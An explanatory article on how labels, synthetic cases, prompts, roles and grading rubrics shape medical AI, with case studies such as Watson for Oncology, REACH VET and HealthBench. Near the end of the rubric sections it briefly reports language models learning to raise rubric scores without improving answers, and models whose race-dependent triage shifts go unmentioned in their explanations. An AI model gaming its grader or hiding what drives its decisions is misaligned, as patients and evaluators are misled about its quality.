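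More than mild retinopathy was also more common among the refused patients. It affected 130 (23%) of the 571 without a result from IDx-DR, compared with 183 (16%) of the 1,145 with one. IDx-DR missed 18 of those 183. If a third of the 130 failed to keep their appointment with a specialist, about 43 cases would go undetected, more than twice as many as the software missed. How safe it is to refuse an image therefore depends on how easily the patient can reach an eye doctor, and access to eye doctors was the original problem in Thailand.

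### Patients who did not exist

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was trained partly on hypothetical patients. In 2018 the news site STAT reported, in an article archived by the AI Incident Database, that internal IBM slides mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Healthcare Dive reported that a senior doctor at IBM's health division had presented the slides in June and July 2017. According to the slides, the problem was largely due to how IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the system. They had used a small number of "synthetic" cases, and the recommendations followed the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer.

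According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering said that it had started with real patients' data and that IBM later decided to use synthetic cases. Inventing patients is defensible because real records are private and often incomplete, contain few examples of rare combinations of illnesses, and show how doctors treated cancer before the newest drugs arrived. A specialist can also write a case for each situation the system should handle.

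When specialists invent patients to train a system, those patients have no outcomes, so the label can only be the treatment the specialist would have prescribed. A team that tests the system on more cases written by the same specialists will learn how well it reproduces their preferences, which may be reasonable in New York but unsuitable elsewhere. Suppose two treatments lead to similar survival, but one requires a hospital visit every weekday for six weeks. A doctor whose patients live nearby might prefer that treatment, but a patient who lives four hours from the nearest hospital might not. Invented cases also contain only the complications that their writers thought of.

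IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation" of its work. It said that Watson for Oncology now covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. The number of hospitals measures sales rather than the quality of the advice. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe recommendations came up while IBM was testing the system and had not gone to real patients. That is a fair point, since testing is meant to find such errors, and STAT reported no deaths. But some customers were unhappy, including a doctor at a Florida hospital who told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases."

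The evidence is leaked slides and public statements, with no published error rate, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the synthetic cases and how much from the small number of specialists. IBM's health project later collapsed and "was sold for parts", according to Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor*.

### Sick and healthy images from different places

A model that detects a disease also needs examples of people without it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few hospitals had enough chest images of infected patients to train a model, so developers combined public collections, often taking the infected patients from one and the comparison patients from another. Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed these models and found that some developers had compared adults who had COVID-19 with young children who did not. A model could do well on that task by using chest size to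 separate the two groups.

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays used shortcuts, including markings that hospitals add to their images. The networks did much worse on images from elsewhere.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images from patients with COVID-19, 900 from hospital A and 100 from hospital B, and 1,000 images from patients without it, 100 from hospital A and 900 from hospital B. A model that labels every image with hospital A's lettering as infected will have a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.90. Testing the model on images held out from this dataset would not expose the problem, because they follow the same pattern. If hospital A then installs the model, every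 new image will have the same lettering and receive the same score, so the AUROC will drop to 0.5.

The obvious remedy is to take both groups from the same hospitals and months, and to match them roughly by age. Developers in early 2020 understandably used the data they had, because collecting matched cases would have meant waiting while patients were dying. But a model that recognised hospitals instead of disease could not help those patients.

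### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

Researchers found many of the known shortcuts by noticing something odd in the images. A more systematic approach is to test whether a network can tell where an image came from. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) applies this test to four widely used collections of chest X-rays. If a network can identify the collection, and disease is more common in one collection than another, it can use the collection as a shortcut for predicting disease.

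G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, turns this idea into a measurement. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it gives two scores to each recorded attribute of the data, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

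utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Y is the label, A is the attribute and H is uncertainty, which is 1 bit when a label is equally likely to be yes or no. In the two-hospital example, knowing the hospital reduces the uncertainty about COVID-19 from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the hospital's utility is 0.53. An attribute that always matched the label would have a utility of 1.

The second score, detectability, measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the image. The researchers train a separate network to predict the attribute and test it on images it was not trained on. If one clinic sees more of the disease, the network might predict the clinic by recognising the disease. Where the disease affects the image, the researchers therefore train one network on the diseased images and another on the rest. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a likely shortcut.

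Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public set of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, each labeled as malignant or not.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

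The three most likely shortcuts concern the image rather than the patient, and probably reflect the camera or the clinic. They were still detectable after the researchers resized all the images. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic that supply images from different cameras. The cancer clinic's images often include a ruler because its staff track the growth of tumours. A model can then learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, which doesn't help someone who photographs a mole with a phone.

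In a dataset with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, a yes-or-no attribute with a utility of 0.05 would match the diagnosis only about 63% of the time. Even this weak an association could harm a model. To estimate how much, the researchers trained models on images with an artificial mark, varying how closely the mark matched the diagnosis. They then tested the models on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. At the utilities in the table, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since few hospitals would have a shortcut that is always wrong.

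The tool cannot show which attributes are legitimate predictors. In intensive care records, ventilator use was highly detectable, but it may be a sound reason to expect a higher risk of death. A missing temperature was also easy to detect, but is harder to defend as a predictor. Someone who knows the ward has to judge whether each attribute is legitimate, just as someone had to judge whether clinicians' orders belonged in a sepsis alert.

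G-AUDIT also examines only recorded attributes. It would have caught the COVID-19 problem if the developers had recorded each image's source, but it would have missed a ruler that nobody had recorded. A low score does not mean that a model will work for everyone. In a dataset that contained only pale skin, the utility of skin colour would be zero, but a model trained on that dataset might fail on dark skin. In a test on 5,201 statements from medical records, the tool rated clinical specialty as a more likely shortcut than race or sex for two of the three tasks. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetric patients were female, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

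### Choosing variables for a suicide risk model

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model called REACH VET since 2017 to find patients at high risk of suicide. According to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, the model identifies the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk at each medical facility. A coordinator passes their names to clinicians, who review each patient's treatment and contact the patient to offer help, such as a plan for staying safe in a crisis.

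The developers trained the original model on the records of 6,360 veterans who had died by suicide between 2009 and 2011, according to the medical news site MDedge. According to a VA scientist's slides, published by the research society ISCTM, the developers used one statistical procedure to decide how many predictors to use and another, elastic net regression, to decide which ones. Elastic net adds a penalty for the weight a model gives to its variables, so a variable tends to stay only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty it adds. The final model had 61 predictors.

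In March 2024 the charity Disabled American Veterans complained that the VA's suicide risk model took retired servicemen as its baseline and ignored military sexual trauma, meaning sexual assault or harassment during service (Government Executive, *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024). *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) summarises an investigation by the Fuller Project, a news organisation, which found that the model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no comparable group of women. The model treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than any factor that mainly affects women, and it left out violence by a partner.

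Statistical selection can produce such a list without anyone intending to neglect women. Most veterans are men, so a variable that matters mostly for women may improve the overall predictions too little to outweigh the penalty for including it. It is unclear whether that happened here or whether nobody proposed sexual trauma as a candidate variable. Either way, the omission also disadvantaged men. One in three women tell a VA clinician that they experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men, so a clinic with 900 men and 100 women would have about 33 women and 18 men who report it.

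The VA introduced REACH VET 2.0 in 2025. It includes military sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors and no longer uses race or ethnicity, which the kidney equation had also dropped. Evan Carey, who was running the department's AI institute, told Congress that the update was meant to keep the model good at finding the veterans at highest risk. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says the developers used data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 predictors, some of them still demographic. It reports better identification of cases and "equitable performance across demographic groups", but gives no figures for either.

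The new variables depend on what women have told their doctors. Anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three women veterans may have experienced military sexual trauma, twice the share who report it to the VA. A woman who experienced it but never told her doctors will get the same score as a woman who didn't, unless their records differ in some other way.

There is more evidence about the original version. Government Executive (2025) reports that the 2021 evaluation linked the programme to more contact with treatment, more safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer non-fatal suicide attempts, but does not mention fewer deaths. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, published in 2025, found that 0.05% of flagged patients, about one in 2,000, died by suicide, and that the model missed 98.1% of suicides.

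The second figure sounds worse than it is. Suicide is rare and hard to predict, so a programme that flags one patient in a thousand will miss most deaths however good its model is. The flagged patients accounted for 1.9% of deaths, about 19 times their share of the population. A false alarm here usually means only an unexpected phone call and an offer of help, so the number of patients staff can contact probably limits the programme more than the harm of false alarms does.

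Adding variables may also do less for women than the critics hoped. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* studied veterans involved with the courts or prisons, another group at high risk, and found that training the model on those veterans alone improved predictions more than adding variables about their legal troubles. The gain was small, at about five more correctly flagged patients a month out of 672, and was in predicting suicide attempts rather than deaths. If women are similar, a model fitted mostly to men could include sexual trauma and still give it the wrong weight for them. The VA could check by training a version on women alone and comparing which women each version flags, though there may be too few suicides among women to give a clear answer.

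## Judgments inside language models used for health

The developers of the VA's suicide model could list its variables and trained it on a recorded outcome. A hospital that uses a language model to answer patients' questions usually has no such list and no single label, because no database holds the right reply to a worried parent. The matter is pressing, since over 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Except where a language model writes the code for another model, people make the framing choices through the instructions they give the language model, the role they ask it to play, the options they let it choose from and the marking scheme they use to grade it.

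### Instructions and answer options

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of how models respond to patients' preferences, includes the full instructions given to the models. They describe the model as an assistant to a physician and tell it to consider a patient's values when someone states them. They require one main recommendation, some alternatives, and scores from 1 to 5 for risk and for how aggressive the treatment is. They don't tell the model to ask about preferences, so a patient who dreads another operation but hasn't said so may get advice that ignores that fear. A doctor who reads one main recommendation will also see a ranking, even if two treatments are equally good.

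The answer options can also affect the result. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), researchers asked models to allocate care between two patients who differed only in a past behaviour that harms health. The models overwhelmingly chose a third option, "decide randomly", even when the researchers reworded it as "flip a coin" or "decline to choose". With only two options, every answer would have favoured one of the patients, and a reader might have taken that for a view about blame. The paper also cites a study of kidney allocation in which models rarely chose to flip a coin, so a third option doesn't always change the result.

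Triage levels are also answer options. The Emergency Severity Index, which many emergency departments use, has five levels. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave models three: stay at home, seek routine or primary care, or seek emergency care. None of these fits a patient who should see a doctor tonight but isn't in danger. Whoever wrote the reference answers had to choose between care that was too slow for her and care that was too urgent, and the models' accuracy was calculated as if that choice were correct.

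### The role a model plays

A 2024 demonstration made it well known that the role given to a language model can change its medical advice. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) described a 14-year-old boy whose height had stayed at the 10th percentile for his age. In a test, his growth hormone peaked at 8 ng/ml, which is below the American cutoff of 10 but above the cutoff of 7 used in many other countries. GPT-4, then a leading model, produced an argument for treatment when prompted to write as his doctor, a refusal to pay for it when prompted to write as his insurer, and advice against seeking it when prompted to write as his parents.

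Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* claims too much when it presents the differences between GPT-4's three letters as a change in the model's "moral and clinical judgment". The doctor's prompt told GPT-4 to request approval and the parents' prompt told it to discourage the boy, so only the insurer's prompt left the decision open to the model. The letters do show that this old model could produce a plausible medical case for either side, which matters to anyone who reads just one of them.

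People still give models such roles. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) told models to act as "a medical prior authorization specialist" and write to insurers on a patient's behalf. It is reasonable to have a model advocate for a patient, provided nobody mistakes the letter for a neutral assessment.

Abdullahi and colleagues ran a better test of how a role affects accuracy. They added one sentence, such as "You are an ED [emergency department] physician", to the instructions of five medical models and changed nothing else. Among 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or a brief blockage of blood to the brain, the emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points. In 201 mostly less urgent cases, they often lowered it, by about 10 points. The roles may have made the models rate every patient as more urgent. That would correct errors in a group where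 most patients need emergency care and create them in a group where few do, without improving the models' medical judgment.

Abdullahi and colleagues point out that neither overrating nor underrating urgency is always the better error. They also could not reliably steer the models toward one or the other. Some models called more cases emergencies when playing a "cautious" physician than when playing a "bold" one, while others called fewer.

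A chatbot's answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three chatbots on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. When the researchers described the patient in the third person, all three chatbots gave a definite recommendation in every case. When they wrote as a patient anxious about treatment, Claude declined to commit in 13 cases and ChatGPT in at most one. Declining may be the right response to a frightened patient, but a hospital that tested the chatbot only on case summaries would not know to expect it.

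Assigning a model a role does not specify how it should weigh one value against another. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to act as experienced physicians in 50 dilemmas. Each dilemma had two defensible options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go home. They also put the dilemmas to 25 American physicians. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model nevertheless gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas.

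Chandak and colleagues then estimated how much weight each model gave to four values: the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Four models gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These figures depend on how the researchers tagged the options. When other physicians redid the tags, only two of the 12 models kept the same order of values, though mostly the same models remained closest to and furthest from the physicians. An individual doctor can favor some values just as strongly, but a patient can ask another doctor. If a hospital uses one model throughout, the same priorities shape the advice for every patient.

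### How HealthBench scores an answer

Many developers grade free-text answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points, because they cannot match such answers to a label. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, so a score does not estimate how often a model answers ordinary questions well.

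*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. Another language model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, with no partial credit. The score for a conversation is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

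and the final result is the average over all conversations, set to zero if it is negative.

Suppose a father writes to a language model at night that his two-year-old has had a fever since the morning and is eating little. One answer lists the warning signs of serious illness and tells him to go to the emergency department now. Another asks whether the child is drinking and explains how to care for her at home, but leaves out the warning signs. Suppose also that two groups of physicians agree on the criteria for grading these answers but disagree on how many points each criterion should be worth.

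| Criterion | Points, first group | Points, second group | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 10 | 6 | "Go now" answer |
| Asks whether the child is drinking | 3 | 5 | "Stay home" answer |
| Explains care at home | 3 | 5 | "Stay home" answer |
| Sends the child to hospital without good reason | −2 | −4 | "Go now" answer |
| **Score of the "go now" answer** | **8/16 = 50%** | **2/16 = 13%** | |
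| **Score of the "stay home" answer** | **6/16 = 38%** | **10/16 = 63%** | |

The first group worries more about missing a serious illness, and the second about a needless night in hospital for the child and about the other patients waiting there. They could agree on every medical fact and still prefer different answers. The points express these preferences, much as the benefit and loss that set the clinic's threshold for phone calls do, but they are spread over thousands of criteria, where few people will look at them.

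*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) makes the choice of weights more visible by offering three sets, one for diagnosis, one for long-term records, and one for communication and safety. A team would have to choose a set before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could pick the one that gives its model the highest score.

Averaging scores is another value judgment. If a model scores 60% in 99 conversations and −100% in one where its advice is dangerous, its average is still 58.4%. Someone who thinks one dangerous answer in a hundred is unacceptable needs a separate rule for dangerous answers.

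### How far the physicians agreed

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians had made using 34 of HealthBench's criteria. Usually two physicians judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who marked at random at that rate would disagree only about 35% of the time.

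Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on whether an answer properly sought missing information, and was 26% for emergency referrals. Vague wording may contribute to the disagreement. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "appropriately recommends urgent care" as an example of a criterion that leaves the grader to decide what counts as appropriate.

Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case. Disagreement was more likely when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but no more likely when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer conversations would reduce disagreement only a little, because Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information and ambiguity explain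 about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The grading model, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. On a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally, where 1 is perfect agreement, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lists 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes. These results support using it as a cheap substitute for a physician, but they don't show that its marks are correct where physicians themselves disagree.

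### Newer rubrics and their critics

Several similar tests followed in 2026. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations with clinicians, MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, and LiveMedBench has 2,756 cases. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) checked the grading criteria in all three for flaws. Some criteria give full points to an answer that does "at least one of the following", and others give nothing unless it does "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split these into separate criteria that shared the points equally, then regraded the same answers.

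In the HealthBench Professional conversations that contained such criteria, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all" criteria raised them by about 19. Across the whole test, splitting both kinds lowered most models' scores by a point or two and did not change the ranking of the six models. In MentalHealthBench, scores mostly rose because over half of its "at least one" criteria are penalties. So how criteria are grouped matters less to a hospital comparing models than to one that requires a minimum score. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a physician who wrote "at least one" may have meant it literally.

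Five language models checked the HealthBench Professional conversations for gaps. In 89% of the conversations, a majority of the models flagged a missing criterion for something the question called for. This is a rough estimate, because the models often disagreed about which criteria were flawed.

In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a different scoring rule for 2,500 Chinese cases. Each case has 30 equally weighted criteria. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit, and one that meets s criteria, from 10 up, earns (s − 9)/21, so 10 criteria earn 5% and 20 earn 52%. The threshold stops a model from collecting credit for scattered correct remarks. But with equal weights, a model can lose as little credit for overlooking a dangerous drug interaction as for forgetting to suggest a follow-up visit. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their weights ignore severity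 and leave this for later work.

They set the minimum at 10 because answers written by physicians met 10.2 criteria on average, or 34%. The 11 models they tested met 40% to 52%. These scores don't show that the models gave better advice, because physicians graded the physicians' answers while a language model graded the others, and a busy doctor may leave out what seems obvious. An answer that mentions everything also scores well on a 30-item rubric, but it may not be one a patient can use.

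Patients might write different criteria. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians compared pairs of answers that already had recorded preferences, mostly from ordinary users. They agreed with those preferences only 60% to 64% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The physicians may have noticed medical errors that users missed, or cared less about whether an answer was easy to follow.

The choices made in writing a rubric have more influence when developers use it to train models as well as to test them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) deals with models that learn to raise their scores without improving their answers. If a rubric rewards length or omits a danger, training on it will push the model to write longer answers or leave out that danger.

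### One word changed in an emergency case

A rubric grades one answer at a time, so it can't show whether a model would have treated another patient differently. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested this with 120 real emergency department cases. They wrote versions of each case that differed only in the patient's stated race, then asked teams of language models to rate each version on the five-point Emergency Severity Index.

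Each team had five copies of one model. The copies answered separately, then read some of each other's answers over two rounds of debate, and a final step combined their views. Five models and four ways of sharing answers made 20 teams, and each team went through the cases three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the Black versions of the cases received more urgent ratings on average than the White versions. The other three runs showed no difference.

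The gaps were consistent in direction but small, about 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. A gap of 0.05 means that in every 100 cases, the Black version is rated one level more urgent in about five more cases than the White version is. The 60 runs reused the same 120 cases and five models, so they are not independent evidence.

The direction of the result alone doesn't establish that it favours Black patients or that it is a welcome correction of past neglect. It doesn't show whether the word "Black" raised the rating or the word "White" lowered it, or which rating suited the patient.

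Wang and colleagues had the hospital's triage level for 60 of the cases. The models matched it exactly in only 35% to 44% of those cases and tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had. For four of the five models, ratings for the Black versions were slightly closer to the hospital's level. By that standard, the White versions were more often rated wrongly. But the hospital's level is also a human judgment, and checking the ratings against later outcomes instead would have its own problem, because outcomes partly reflect how quickly staff saw each patient.

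Wang and colleagues argue that the gap is harmful in either direction, because urgent care for one patient takes staff from another and care should depend on need. This is a good argument for giving both versions the same rating, but what that rating should be depends partly on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a longer wait for everyone else.

They call the problem disparity laundering because each decision looks reasonable by itself. When two of the models were prompted to explain their decisions, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race. Telling the final step to be fair, or hiding race from it, changed the gap by about 0.02 at most because the earlier answers already contained the difference. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams.

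The proposed remedy is to show each of the five copies a different version of the patient. When all the copies could read one another's answers, this cut the gap between those that saw a Black patient and those that saw a White one by 67% to 94%. A simpler method is to leave race out from the start, which makes the two versions identical. Doing so barely changed accuracy, but other details in real records can still reveal a patient's race.

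### The same facts in a different conversation

A model's answer can change even when the wording of a case stays the same. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models how strongly they would recommend each of two patients for treatment. Treatment had an 85% chance of success for Person A and an 82.5% chance for Person B, and success would give either of them about 20 quality-adjusted life years. The researchers told the models to focus on clinical factors.

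The researchers then asked again with one added sentence that contrasted the patients, for instance by saying that Person B had a lower income. The model could see its first answer in one set-up but not in the other. They compared the two set-ups for eight attributes in each of the four models. The effect of the added sentence differed clearly in 16 of the 32 comparisons, when chance would produce one or two. In 11 of the 16, the sentence moved the model further towards Person B when the model could see its first answer. In the other five it moved the model less, and four of those came from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

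Gibson and colleagues suggest that a model treats the second question as a sign that the new sentence matters. Consistent with this, repeating the question unchanged or adding an irrelevant case number had no clear effect, and loaded wording often had a larger effect. When the sentence used terms such as "disadvantaged background", GPT-5-mini put Person B ahead in nearly every run.

The effects were largest when the patients' prospects were almost equal, and they disappeared when Person A stood to gain five more years. The test was also artificial. A hospital might reasonably decide to prioritize someone who cares for a relative over another patient with similar prospects, but it would be much harder to justify doing so only when the software happens to have kept its previous answer.

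## Tests that show whether a framing is sound

In a formulation audit, a hospital can test most framing choices much as Gibson and colleagues tested their prompts, by changing one choice and comparing the results. Ordinary evaluation can't do this because it keeps the framing fixed.

### What ordinary evaluation leaves out

Developers usually hold back some of their records, have the model predict the labels in them, and measure the error. Let Y be the outcome that matters for the decision, L the label and R the model's score. Then

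developers measure: the average error of R as a prediction of L, among patients who have a label

the hospital needs: the average error of R as a prediction of Y, among all patients the model will score

The held-back records have the same kind of label as the training records and come from the same kind of patient, so adding more of them would make the first figure more precise but no closer to the second. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, that no basic check will reveal a wrong target. In their work with hospitals and insurers, wrong targets caused bias far more often than poor accuracy in one group did, though they give no count.

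Many auditors calculate accuracy separately for each group of patients. This check uses the same label, so it has the same fault. It can also raise false alarms. Suppose a model estimates every patient's risk exactly, and the hospital flags anyone above 20%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk | 900 | 500 |
| Patients with a 30% risk | 100 | 500 |
| Patients who fall ill | 120 | 200 |
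| Flagged patients who fall ill | 30 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |

Sensitivity is lower in group 1 because a smaller share of its patients are high-risk, not because the model's risk estimates are wrong. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model should usually perform differently across groups whose health differs. They suggest re-weighting the patients so that the groups being compared have similar mixes. Counting each high-risk patient in group 1 nine times makes half of the group high-risk, as in group 2, and raises its sensitivity to 75%.

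Re-weighting explains a gap in accuracy, but it cannot expose a bad label, such as one that misses more illness in one group than in another. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such a label from the records without knowing something about how the bias arose. A badly fitted model can also pass the re-weighted comparison if it is equally bad for every group.

### Writing down the target first

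The easiest test requires only talking to the people who use the model and reading its documentation. The playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues describes an imagined health system whose staff say their software predicts "risk". The auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that it predicts cost. Staff say they use it to select patients for extra help, so the auditor records need for care as what it should predict. The playbook recommends doing this for every model an organisation uses, and gives examples.

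| Tool | What it should predict | What it predicts | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Patients who could not get there |
| Onset of disease | New disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Patients whose doctors miss or do not code it |
| Mobility score for discharge | Inability to live at home without help | Physical movement and daily activities | Patients who cannot afford help at home |

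The team should also list rival labels and say what difference between them would change its mind. It should date the document before anyone sees results, just as it should choose a rubric's weights in advance. The document contains only what its writers thought of, so a team that doesn't consult anyone who arranges patients' transport may not realise that "any missed appointment" is a problematic label.

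### Scoring one model against several outcomes

With the list of rival labels, a hospital can test a model it has already bought, even if the vendor won't reveal how it works. The hospital needs each patient's score, group and later outcomes. Staff sort patients into bands by score and, within each band, compare the average outcome between groups, with margins of error. They repeat the comparison for each outcome on the list, using the same scores. The bands around the hospital's cut-off matter most. Researchers ran this test on the care management scores in 2019.

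Obermeyer and colleagues used a similar approach in an emergency department that sorted patients partly by how many resources a nurse expected them to use. Doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the team identified those conditions in the records. The existing rules caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients, although the playbook gives no figures. The team focused on missed emergencies because an unnecessary early assessment does little harm.

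The choice of scores and patients matters as well as the choice of outcome. For an alert, staff should use only scores from before treatment began. For a diagnostic model, they also need some outcome for untested patients.

If the groups differ on one outcome but not on another, someone has to interpret the disagreement. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out what each result implies by using causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Many recorded outcomes are effects of need, since illness leads to costs, diagnoses and admissions. Such an outcome L is an unbiased proxy for need Y if patients with equal need have the same distribution of L whichever group A they belong to:

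L ⊥ A | Y

Cost is a biased proxy by this definition because equally ill Black and White patients have different costs. If patients with the same score differ by group on an unbiased proxy, they must also differ by group in need. But they can differ in need without differing on the proxy, because a noisy proxy can hide the difference.

Other proxies cause the outcome that matters, as high blood pressure causes stroke. Such a proxy is unbiased if patients with the same proxy value have the same distribution of the outcome in every group. If the groups then have the same blood pressure at each score, they will also have the same rate of strokes, but a difference in blood pressure does not by itself prove a difference in strokes.

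Mhasawade and colleagues also show that correcting a model against a biased proxy can do further harm. They used a synthetic version of the care management records to train a model that predicted costs without using race. Among patients with the same score, White patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Someone who trusted the cost figures would conclude that the model favoured Black patients and might add race as an input to fix this. When the researchers added race, costs became equal at the 55th percentile, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. The change presumably lowered Black patients' scores, so they had to be even sicker to reach the same score.

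The method requires at least one unbiased proxy, and Mhasawade and colleagues don't explain how to recognise a biased proxy without one. They treat chronic conditions as unbiased, but patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. Here the flaw probably makes the result conservative, because if Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the real gap is larger than the measured one. In other cases it could hide the gap entirely, so the playbook recommends checking several measures, including laboratory results.

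### Retraining on rival labels

Scoring an existing model shows that its label is poor, but not which patients would be selected under a better label. To find out, a team trains one model per label, using the same patients, inputs and method. It then ranks a separate group of patients with each model, fills the available places from each ranking, and compares the patients selected.

Suppose a clinic's nurse can take on 30 of its 1,000 patients, and 200 of the patients belong to group B, which has poorer access to care. Using earlier records, the clinic trains one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions, then ranks the 1,000 patients with each model. A year later, it finds that the patients had 1,300 active conditions in total and cost $8 million, and that 100 of them had an unplanned admission.

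| | On both lists | Cost list only | Illness list only | Full cost list | Full illness list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 18 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| Patients from group B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 (13% of list) | 8 (27% of list) |
| Active conditions | 108 | 36 | 60 | 144 (11% of total) | 168 (13% of total) |
| Cost | $0.90m | $0.48m | $0.24m | $1.38m (17% of total) | $1.14m (14% of total) |
| Patients admitted | 9 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 14 |

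The lists overlap by 60%, so whether 24 patients get the nurse's help depends on the choice of label. A performance figure averaged over all 1,000 patients could easily hide this, since 958 of them are on neither list. As expected, each list does best on the outcome its model was trained to predict. Admissions are a fairer comparison because neither model was trained on them. The illness list does slightly better there, but a difference of two patients could easily be chance.

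The share of group B doubles from one list to the other. That count is exact for these patients, but it is weaker evidence about next year's patients. Only six patients from group B appear on one list but not the other, and five of them gain their place under the illness label. If the label made no real difference to group B, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. The clinic could repeat the comparison on several earlier years before concluding that one label favours group B.

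Retraining a model on different labels can compare only the labels that are in the records, and these may all have the same fault. For example, health care costs and recorded chronic conditions both miss illness in patients who never see a doctor.

### Mixing the labels

The clinic could also combine the two models. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, study every weighted average of the predictions from several models. With K models, a patient's combined score is

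w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K

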